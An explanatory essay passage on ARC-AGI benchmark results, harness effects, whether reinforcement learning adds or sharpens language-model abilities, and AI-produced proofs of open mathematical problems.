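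Cao's company, Unreasonable Labs, hasn't provided clear evidence for his side either. It says its neurosymbolic platform designed a strong, flexible, light sheet for 3D printing, with layered scales like those of a butterfly's wing. Transformer's reporter and her editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and got a similar design that looked passable to them, though neither is an expert. Scientists had also been publishing on lattices inspired by butterfly wings for decades, so the idea was probably in the model's training data.

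### Language models that write the programs

The strongest reason to doubt that this path needs its own researchers is that language models have begun to do program synthesis themselves. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra run code while it played. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on screen. In longer games, it built small software libraries.

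This setup includes most of Chollet's 2024 design. The language model guides the search for programs, the computer runs them, and the game shows whether they work. Python was already available, so nobody had to design a special language of ten operations. AlphaEvolve works in much the same way. If this approach continues to improve, companies that train language models will get program synthesis without treating it as a separate research path.

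A growing library is still missing. Astra's tools were specific to each game, whereas Chollet wants a form of continual learning in which a system carries useful pieces from one problem to quite different ones and improves its intuition as it does so.

Dedicated symbolic systems can also cost very little to run. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, which uses no neural network. It starts with built-in knowledge of basic patterns and searches for the program that best compresses the examples. On the public puzzles of the second ARC benchmark, it scored 13.33%, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger report that this score is level with the top three competition entries of 2025, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost, although those entries were tested on a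 different, private set of puzzles.

A score of 13% is still low, and Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. They scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard by combining AlexNot with the neural system that won the previous year. A language model could in principle call a program like AlexNot as a tool, much as it calls a calculator, but someone would still have to design the tool unless the model could write an equally good one itself.

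## What the ARC puzzle results show

François Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019 to test how efficiently a system learns something new. People working on most of the research paths have since tried to solve them, making ARC the best-documented contest between the paths. Systems built around language models at first failed badly on each of the benchmark's three versions, but have now scored above 90% on all of them. The cause of the improvement is disputed, because better reasoning, added search and practice on similar puzzles would all have raised the scores.

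### The puzzles and the human testers

The first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, use the same format. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with up to 30 cells on each side, and a rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. The solver gets two attempts and no credit unless every cell is right. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two simple puzzles. The solver has to extract a coloured checkerboard from a grey background in one and draw diamonds symmetrically around short red lines in the other.

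ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, requires longer chains of reasoning than the first version. In a made-up example, each shape slides towards the wall of its own colour, but a shape with a hole first makes a quarter turn, and where it stops determines which shape moves next. Each rule is easy by itself, but the solver can't predict the final grid without working through the moves in order. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle in the first version and about 300 seconds in the second, according to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

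ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player can press a few keys or click a cell, and nothing happens between moves. In one game, judging from GPT-6 Astra's notes, the player clicks controls that lengthen, shorten or rotate coloured mechanisms. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

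ARC Prize often states that humans can solve 100% of each version, which is true of people collectively but not of a typical person. Two people who tried ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, while the average online worker in a New York University study solved 77% of a public set. At least two people solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, but Vahdati and colleagues report that the average participant scored 60%. For ARC-AGI-3, ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them completed.

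### Test sets and scoring

ARC Prize divides each benchmark into sets with different levels of secrecy. Anyone can practise on the public set. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a semi-private set, which could leak because the companies' servers receive the puzzles. It reserves a fully private set for its contests. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 55 in each of the other two sets.

On the grid puzzles, the score is simply the percentage solved. ARC-AGI-3 also takes account of the number of actions. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a, the agent's score for that level is

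(h/a)²

with a small bonus for beating the baseline. Later levels count for more. Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 10 actions each, and an agent completes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625. With weights of 1 to 5, the total is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625)/15, or about 11%. An agent can therefore complete most of the levels and still get a low score, and one that halves its actions on every level can quadruple its score.

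The human baseline is also fairly demanding. At launch it was set by the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize has since moved it towards the median. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### From program search to reasoning models

Pretraining alone has done much worse than the other methods. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that in March 2026, after years of growth in data and computing power, the newest language models without test-time reasoning still performed poorly on ARC-AGI-1.

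| Method | System | Test set | Score | Cost per puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search through hand-made operations | 2020 contest winner | ARC-AGI-1, private | about 20% | not given |
| Training on the puzzle at hand | ARChitects, 2024 | ARC-AGI-1, private | 53.5% | not given |
| Training on the puzzle at hand | NVARC, 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24% | $0.20 |
| Reasoning model | Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 37.6% | $2.20 |
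| Harness around a reasoning model | Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro, 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 54% | $31 |
| Reasoning model | Claude Opus 5, 2026 | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 90.4% | not given |

The program that won in 2020 tried combinations of hand-written operations, and similar programs dominated the contest for three more years. In 2024 the leading teams turned to test-time training. They took a pretrained network and trained it further on each puzzle's examples before it answered, so its weights changed from puzzle to puzzle. NVARC used this method with a 4-billion-parameter model and many artificial puzzles.

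Contest entries run under tight limits on computing power, while reasoning models have had far more available, so the table doesn't compare the methods at equal cost. In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set, and its most expensive runs cost about $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of this saving to running fewer attempts in parallel, which suggests that better models needed less brute-force sampling.

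Their survey of 82 approaches through February 2026 also found that every kind of system did two to three times worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. They took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on combining rules. Later results have weakened that conclusion for the largest models. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported scores of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. The drop remains large for small systems trained on little data.

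### Refinement loops

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls refinement loops the central theme of that year's progress. A refinement loop repeatedly tries, checks and revises a solution to a single puzzle. It checks each solution against the puzzle's example pairs, although a wrong rule may fit all of them by luck. Three of the systems in the report use refinement loops to improve quite different things.

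In SOAR, by Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, a language model writes candidate programs for a puzzle, and an evolutionary search revises the promising ones. SOAR then trains the model on records of these searches so that the model proposes better programs, much as AlphaZero's network learned from its tree search. For example, if a program has six steps, raising the chance of picking each step correctly from 50% to 70% would cut the average number of attempts from 64 to about 8.5.

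SOAR did this without a hand-made programming language or a collection of human solutions. How well it did is less clear, because ARC Prize's two accounts differ. Chollet and colleagues write that it improved open-source performance on ARC-AGI-1 "by up to 52%", which would raise a score of 30% to about 46%. An earlier post, ARC Prize (2025), gives "up to 52%", which would make 52% the final score. Neither account names the test set.

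The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has only 7 million parameters and tries to solve a puzzle by repeatedly improving its answer. It starts with a guess at the output grid and a list of numbers that serves as working notes. In each round, the network updates the notes several times, using the puzzle and its current guess, and then revises the guess. It gives its answer after up to 16 rounds. Its reported scores are 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, again without a named test set.

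CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Andrew Gu, trains a network on a single puzzle without showing it any others. The network's 76,000 parameters start at random values, and training takes about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Training searches for the shortest description of the puzzle, counting the bits needed to specify the network and to correct its errors. Three output grids of 10 × 10 cells would take about 1,000 bits to store cell by cell. A rule that produces all three can be much shorter, so searching for a short description pushes the network towards the rule. This is a practical method related to Solomonoff's preference for short programs. CompressARC solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation set and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

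These small systems are good evidence that some of the puzzles require no knowledge of the world and no language model. They also make a high score on ARC-AGI-1 weaker evidence of general intelligence. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that a transformer with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data alone, solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles after roughly four hours on one chip. If the company's own figure is right, a network that can do nothing except ARC puzzles scored roughly as well on the public set as o3 did on the semi-private set. The network scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

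A refinement loop can also run outside a commercial model. Poetiq built one around Gemini 3 Pro, which raised its score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Soon afterwards, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% at $13.62 per puzzle without an outside loop. Deep Think also uses a lot of computation, so its result doesn't show that the extra attempts were unnecessary. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, it used 138,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with 96 for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Chollet and colleagues had expected companies to build such loops into their own systems, and Deep Think appears to be an example.

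### ARC-AGI-3 and the harness gap

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games. That was the best result in ARC Prize's table for the ARC-AGI-3 launch in March 2026. Scores on the same games rose quickly with later models. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own method of managing long conversations.

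OpenAI had found in July that this software can greatly affect scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and short notes but not the thinking behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens.

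The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted general settings of this kind but considers harnesses off limits if they are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result for each model. Its figures for Astra on the semi-private games show how the harness's effect changes with reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model thinks.

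| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More thinking hardly helps with the Provider Adapter but helps a lot with the Standard harness, except that turning reasoning off there works better than setting it to low. This may be because a model with reasoning off does its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model on low effort does some of its thinking privately and loses it. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits OpenAI's account of what went wrong for Sol.

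Most of the 37-point gap probably comes from lost memory. Astra's weights were the same in both tests, and the Provider Adapter gave it no rules, list of good moves or way to check a plan. A person who had to forget her reasoning after every move and rely on short notes would also play worse. The model therefore supplies most of the ability to work out a new game, but it can use that ability fully only if it can build on its earlier reasoning. Since its weights never changed, what it learned about a particular game was in the record of that reasoning.

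ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. The Standard harness is also better for comparing companies. As TNW points out, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still an eightfold difference.

The better result also cost less, at $18,817 for the 55 games compared with $26,098 for the other. It cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

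Results from harnesses that impose a method are harder to interpret. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. They report a score of 98.98% using Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's Fable 5. But when a game scored below 80, they reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score. ARC Prize has not verified the result, and its own demonstration program gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. *Schema* (2026), a paper on the same system, notes that the games outside the public set are not available for general academic use.

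NVIDIA similarly claims that its AVO agent system raised Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. The 30% matches Opus 5's score on the semi-private games, so if the 100% comes from the public games, the comparison exaggerates what AVO added.

Even so, such results make it likely that models had more ability than their official scores reflected. Opus 4.8 could apparently infer the rules of many games once it was given a procedure. But people supplied that procedure, and it may not work on every game. ARC Prize tested a harness from Duke University researchers that raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another.

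### Practice, search or general reasoning

Companies may have trained their models on ARC-like material. ARC Prize believes this happened with the first two versions of ARC, intentionally or not. A company can do this by having a model invent puzzles in the same format, solve them and check the answers, then training it on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of such puzzles, a private puzzle is no longer very new to the model.

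ARC Prize's main evidence is a remark in the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize had given it grids of digits without mentioning ARC or colours, but the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which is the correct ARC colour scheme. It had clearly seen ARC data before. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, so the model could have learned the colour scheme from ordinary web pages, and the remark doesn't establish that Google trained it for the test. Chollet and colleagues admit they can't measure how much such exposure helped.

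The sharp drop in scores at ARC-AGI-3's launch is better evidence that practice mattered. If Opus 4.6 had solved the grid puzzles mainly through general reasoning, it would probably have scored more than 0.50% on games that ordinary people can finish. The harness and the severe scoring formula explain some of that failure. But even if better memory had tripled Opus 4.6's score, as it did Sol's, it would have reached only 1.5%.

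ARC Prize deliberately made ARC-AGI-3's private games unlike its public ones, so prior exposure to the format can explain less of a model's score, though training on many other puzzle games could still help. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public. It also reports results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before its first move. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the genre, though his tests can't identify what Anthropic used.

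Witness is one person's benchmark, and part of the difference may come from ARC-AGI-3's scoring, which turns moderate gains in efficiency into large gains in score. Witness is still the best available check on Opus 5, because ARC Prize's explanation, stronger logical reasoning, is based on reading the model's attempts. No comparable check is available for Astra, and outsiders don't know which games it trained on.

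Search explains more of the results on the grid puzzles than on the games. On the grid puzzles, extra attempts add only to the computing bill, and Poetiq's results show that they help. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, trying moves at random uses up actions and ruins the score. Astra must have found most of its plans before acting, because it typically needed about half as many actions as the human baseline. It also scored 96.7% with no reasoning effort, so a long private search before each move is unlikely to explain its results.

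That leaves general reasoning as a large part of the explanation for Astra's result, probably with help from practice on similar games. Models have also beaten each new benchmark sooner. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 about one, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months. This could be because models are becoming more general, because companies are getting quicker at training for a new format, or both. ARC Prize itself cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

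### What each position got right and wrong

Anyone who expected pretraining alone to solve these puzzles was wrong. The broader scaling view, which also relies on RL and test-time compute, did well. In July 2026, Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* extrapolated the trend and predicted that ARC-AGI-3 would be saturated by the end of the year, which seemed bold when the best score was 7.8%. But the scaling view gave no reason to expect CompressARC, which solved a fifth of an evaluation set with 76,000 parameters and no prior data.

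Chollet was right about pretraining and right that systems would have to adapt to each puzzle when given it. His preferred method, searching through symbolic programs, has a weaker record. Since 2024 the contest winners have trained neural networks instead, and outsiders know of no such search in the best general models. ARC Prize also thought that ARC-AGI-3 would require new ideas, but OpenAI hasn't described any in Astra.

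The results fit the convergence view quite well, since the high scores on ARC-AGI-2 came from language models combined with RL, a harness or both. But the view is so loose that almost any successful system would have supported it. A purely symbolic program or a small network at the top of ARC-AGI-3 would have counted strongly against it.

Astra's success is evidence against LeCun's claim about prediction, but not against his narrower point about perception, because an ARC game gives the model an exact grid rather than a blurred camera image.

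ARC-AGI-3 also rewards learning from the consequences of one's own actions, which is what Richard Sutton asks for. A model with frozen weights was very good at this within a single game, which people finish in about 20 minutes or less. The benchmark doesn't test whether the model could keep learning for months, because each game is new and forgetting it afterwards doesn't lower the score.

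## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or sharpen existing ones?

Many replies to the charge that language models only imitate people rely on RL. For example, Abram's claim that RL raised the limit set by human writing depends on RL teaching a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. But RL may only make a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce after pretraining, which researchers call sharpening. If sharpening is all RL does, it brings a language model closer to the limit set by human writing without raising it.

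### Pass@k and the crossing curves

To distinguish the two, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem, before and after RL. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over the problems in a test. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k for that problem is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model, meaning one that has only been pretrained, has a 2% success rate on each problem in a test. After reinforcement learning, its success rate rises to 60% on four fifths of the problems and falls to zero on the rest.

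| Attempts (k) | Base model | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0% | 48.0% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 78.0% |
| 16 | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| 64 | 72.6% | 80.0% |
| 256 | 99.4% | 80.0% |

The trained model is the better choice for a single answer. But with 80 or more attempts, the base model solves more of the problems, and the trained model can never solve more than 80% of them.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found curves that cross like this. They compared versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after RL. On every mathematics benchmark, the trained model was ahead at k = 1, but the base model overtook it after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. Tests of coding and of mathematics with pictures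 showed the same pattern.

The team also ran RL training on 2,000 competition problems, with eight attempts at each. First-try accuracy on those problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell as training went on. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did better, raising pass@k at every k for a 7-billion-parameter model. So a network of that size can have abilities that RL did not produce.

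Some of the base model's right answers were lucky guesses, but luck doesn't explain the crossing. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics contest used in these tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have a pass@1,024 of 64%. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On a set of school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. On the AIME, it had one for five of six, leaving out an unclear case, and the trained model had one for four of six. The crossing also appeared in coding, where a guess will almost never pass all the tests.

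Yue and colleagues have less evidence for the stronger claim that every line of reasoning in the trained model was already in the base model. Part of that evidence is that the base model assigns quite high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems. The claim also depends on how many attempts are allowed because, as they acknowledge, random typing would produce every proof given enough attempts.

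### Why other studies found new abilities

Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake its base model. ProRL, a study by Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and others cited in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), claims in its title that "prolonged reinforcement learning expands reasoning boundaries". *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims a similar gain from training a model on easier problems before harder ones.

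These claims conflict with the 2025 result less than they seem to, because a model can begin to solve new problems even as the total number it solves falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. The model began to solve some problems that it had failed in all 256 attempts, but as training continued, there were more and more others that the model stopped solving. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed in all of eight tries, pass@256 rose above the base model's. Training on problems that the model already solved more often could lower pass@256.

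The first of these results calls for some caution. A problem that a model solves 0.3% of the time has a 46% chance of going unsolved in all 256 attempts, so the untrained model would also have "newly" solved a few problems in a second test. The second result is more convincing because it concerns the total for the whole benchmark.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) also counts gains and losses separately to explain why studies disagree. Its experiments suggest that RL leaves a model's internal representations largely unchanged, so the model improves mostly on easy problems. It can learn some hard ones, but it forgets easy ones in the process. Suppose a base model can solve 80 of 100 problems within 256 attempts, and training adds 6 and loses 10. The total falls to 76, and researchers who report only the total will conclude that RL added nothing. The model forgets less on tasks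 unlike the training problems, so the same six gains would raise the total there. Two teams could therefore train models in the same way and reach opposite conclusions because they chose different tests.

The forgetting happens because basic RL learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, while updates from easier problems keep changing the same weights. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, all eight attempts in a group will fail 85% of the time, and the other updates may push that 2% towards zero. With 32 attempts per problem, the chance that all of them fail drops to 52%. Yue and colleagues tried 32, and pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher.

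This is a problem for combining RL with search. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts and a verifier are worth using on borderline problems. A model that has lost the ability to solve those problems does better alone but worse within a search. The paper proposes protecting this ability during training, but acknowledges that doing so only preserves what the base model could already do. To go further, it recommends adding methods such as search, tools or a stronger teacher.

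Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and RL raises the model's success rate on each step from 50% to 90%. Its chance of completing the solution rises from about one in a million to 12%. None of the steps is new, but the model can now solve a problem that the base model almost never solved. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this compounding of failures across steps the "multiplicative barrier" and argues that RL overcomes it by improving existing skills. On this account, the two sides are describing the same change, one in the individual steps and the other in the ability to solve the whole problem.

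Even a single study's results can support both answers. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, report that RL raised first-try accuracy from 58.0% to 61.3% and the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) from 94.5% to 96.9%. They say this proves the model already had the knowledge. That is fair for most of the problems, but RL also reduced the share left unsolved after 256 attempts, whereas Yue's team had found that RL increased it.

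Their examination of the model's activity is better evidence for sharpening. They planted mistakes in worked solutions and trained probes to detect them from that activity at 13 stages of training. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout. So the model didn't develop a clearer internal representation of mistakes. But the training added only three points to first-try accuracy, so it may have been too slight to change much.

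In small models, then, RL mostly sharpens existing abilities, occasionally adds new ones, and often removes some. It is hard to say how far this applies to the largest models. One of the coding models in Yue's study was trained with RL for 832 steps on about 12,000 samples, and leading developers can train for much longer. Nobody outside OpenAI can test GPT-6 Astra's base model by giving it 256 attempts at a problem, so the evidence for the best systems has to come from what the finished model can do.

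### Astra on open Erdős problems

A model can't simply have copied its solution to an open problem from the training text, if the problem really is open. OpenAI staff wrongly announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that the model had found existing papers he had missed.

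Bloom has since helped design a proper test. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose them from 652 unsolved ones as the most interesting and apparently the hardest. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, without human help or internet access. It gets one attempt, with a limit of $300 of computing and 72 hours. A separate program then checks that the proof is valid and that it settles exactly the stated conjecture.

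A pre-release version of Astra solved two of the 68, and the four other models solved none. Astra also disproved a third one during the run, but that cost $405. In less systematic attempts, some with larger budgets, it solved five in all.

| Problem | Question | Astra's answer | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | If all subsets of n whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
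| 74 | Can a graph that is very nearly two-colourable always need infinitely many colours, however slight the departure? | No | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Must the number of primes dividing the pairwise sums of n numbers grow faster than log n? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Does every graph with enough edges contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Can the edge limit for graphs that avoid some pattern grow at any rational power from 1 up to 2? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

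Problem 1 dates from 1931. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have the required property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős suspected that the largest of n such numbers could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can fall below any fraction, however small, if n is large enough.

The last two rows show that one attempt isn't a good measure of what a model can do. Epoch AI, which ran the tests, made 172 completed attempts at 56 of the remaining problems, or about three each, and all failed. If Astra could solve a problem one time in five, it would still fail three attempts in a row about half the time, so it may be able to solve some of these. More attempts are expensive, though. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, while finding all five solutions cost more than $220,000.

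Writing proofs in Lean also makes the task harder. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of another Erdős problem, which an OpenAI model had solved earlier in an 18-page proof. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the original could just cite.

The score also went out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through a single release by OpenAI.

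These results are strong evidence that a language-model system can go beyond what people have written down. They don't show how much RL contributed, because Astra also had its pretraining, a library of 476,000 mathematics papers, algebra software and many hours of reasoning. Its base model might be able to find the same proofs with an astronomical number of attempts, but that would hardly matter in practice because nobody could afford to run that many.

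### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and used one fixed procedure for most of the results. Each of these took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The article names two exceptions, a result about the Riemann zeta function and a special case of the Hodge conjecture.

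Little else is known about the method. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI published summaries of some of the model's reasoning but not the prompts. OpenAI also withheld the problems the model failed to solve. We can't infer a success rate from the 372 families and 4,000 problems (about 9%), because OpenAI published only what it considered significant and we don't know how hard the rest were.

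About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The count is 719 because OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI revised 14 more. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

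Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs without a Lean version contain errors, possibly serious ones. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era in mathematics. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague couldn't make sense of the solution to one of his favourite problems.

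These judgements are compatible, since a proof can be correct but almost unreadable. Number theorist Dongryul Kim said the Hodge result had simplified his own work, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays his remarks from the Financial Times, adds that nobody had yet verified it.

A Lean proof doesn't always verify the argument in the paper that comes with it, either. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The model worked on it for about 88 hours, and formalisation and checking took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean code don't match.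 Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

The origin of the ideas is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on Navier–Stokes, building on a programme that Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) traces to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They alleged that OpenAI had seen their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. If they are right, the solution is weaker evidence of what a model can discover unaided. The Erdős benchmark is better evidence of this, though its problems are less famous, because Epoch AI fixed the list in advance and published the failures.

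### New proofs and new concepts

Sceptics such as Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who argued against Abram, can accept all of these proofs and keep their main objection. They think that general intelligence requires creating new concepts, and that a long list of solved problems is little evidence of it. A proof answers a question that somebody has already stated, while a new concept changes which questions people can ask and often makes many old problems easier at once. Évariste Galois, for example, introduced groups to explain which equations have solutions by formula. Mathematicians later used groups in geometry and physicists used them to classify particles, neither of which Galois had in mind.

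Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas in a new way, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed. Some of Astra's proofs look like this. Its proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture (problem 548), which had been open since 1962, is short and works by counting the orderings of a graph's vertices. It found three different proofs for problem 126, all elementary. For problem 1, it used a sequence of matrices. While trying to understand that argument, Bloom restated it in terms of lattices, which he found more natural.

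The hardest case for the sceptics is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library used several independent checkers to certify the statement and the proof within about a day.

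Alpöge says he steered the work towards the right setting and that Claude then found the decisive step. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) describes this step as a long chain of "theta lifts", which replace an ingredient that is available in a related problem but hard to find for whole numbers. Theta lifts are an established tool, so the novelty would lie in chaining them for this purpose. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the proof in many ways a victory for human mathematics, because it rests on structures that people built. Most human breakthroughs also rest on such structures, so a sceptic who discounts this one for that reason would have to conclude that very few mathematicians have ever had a new concept.

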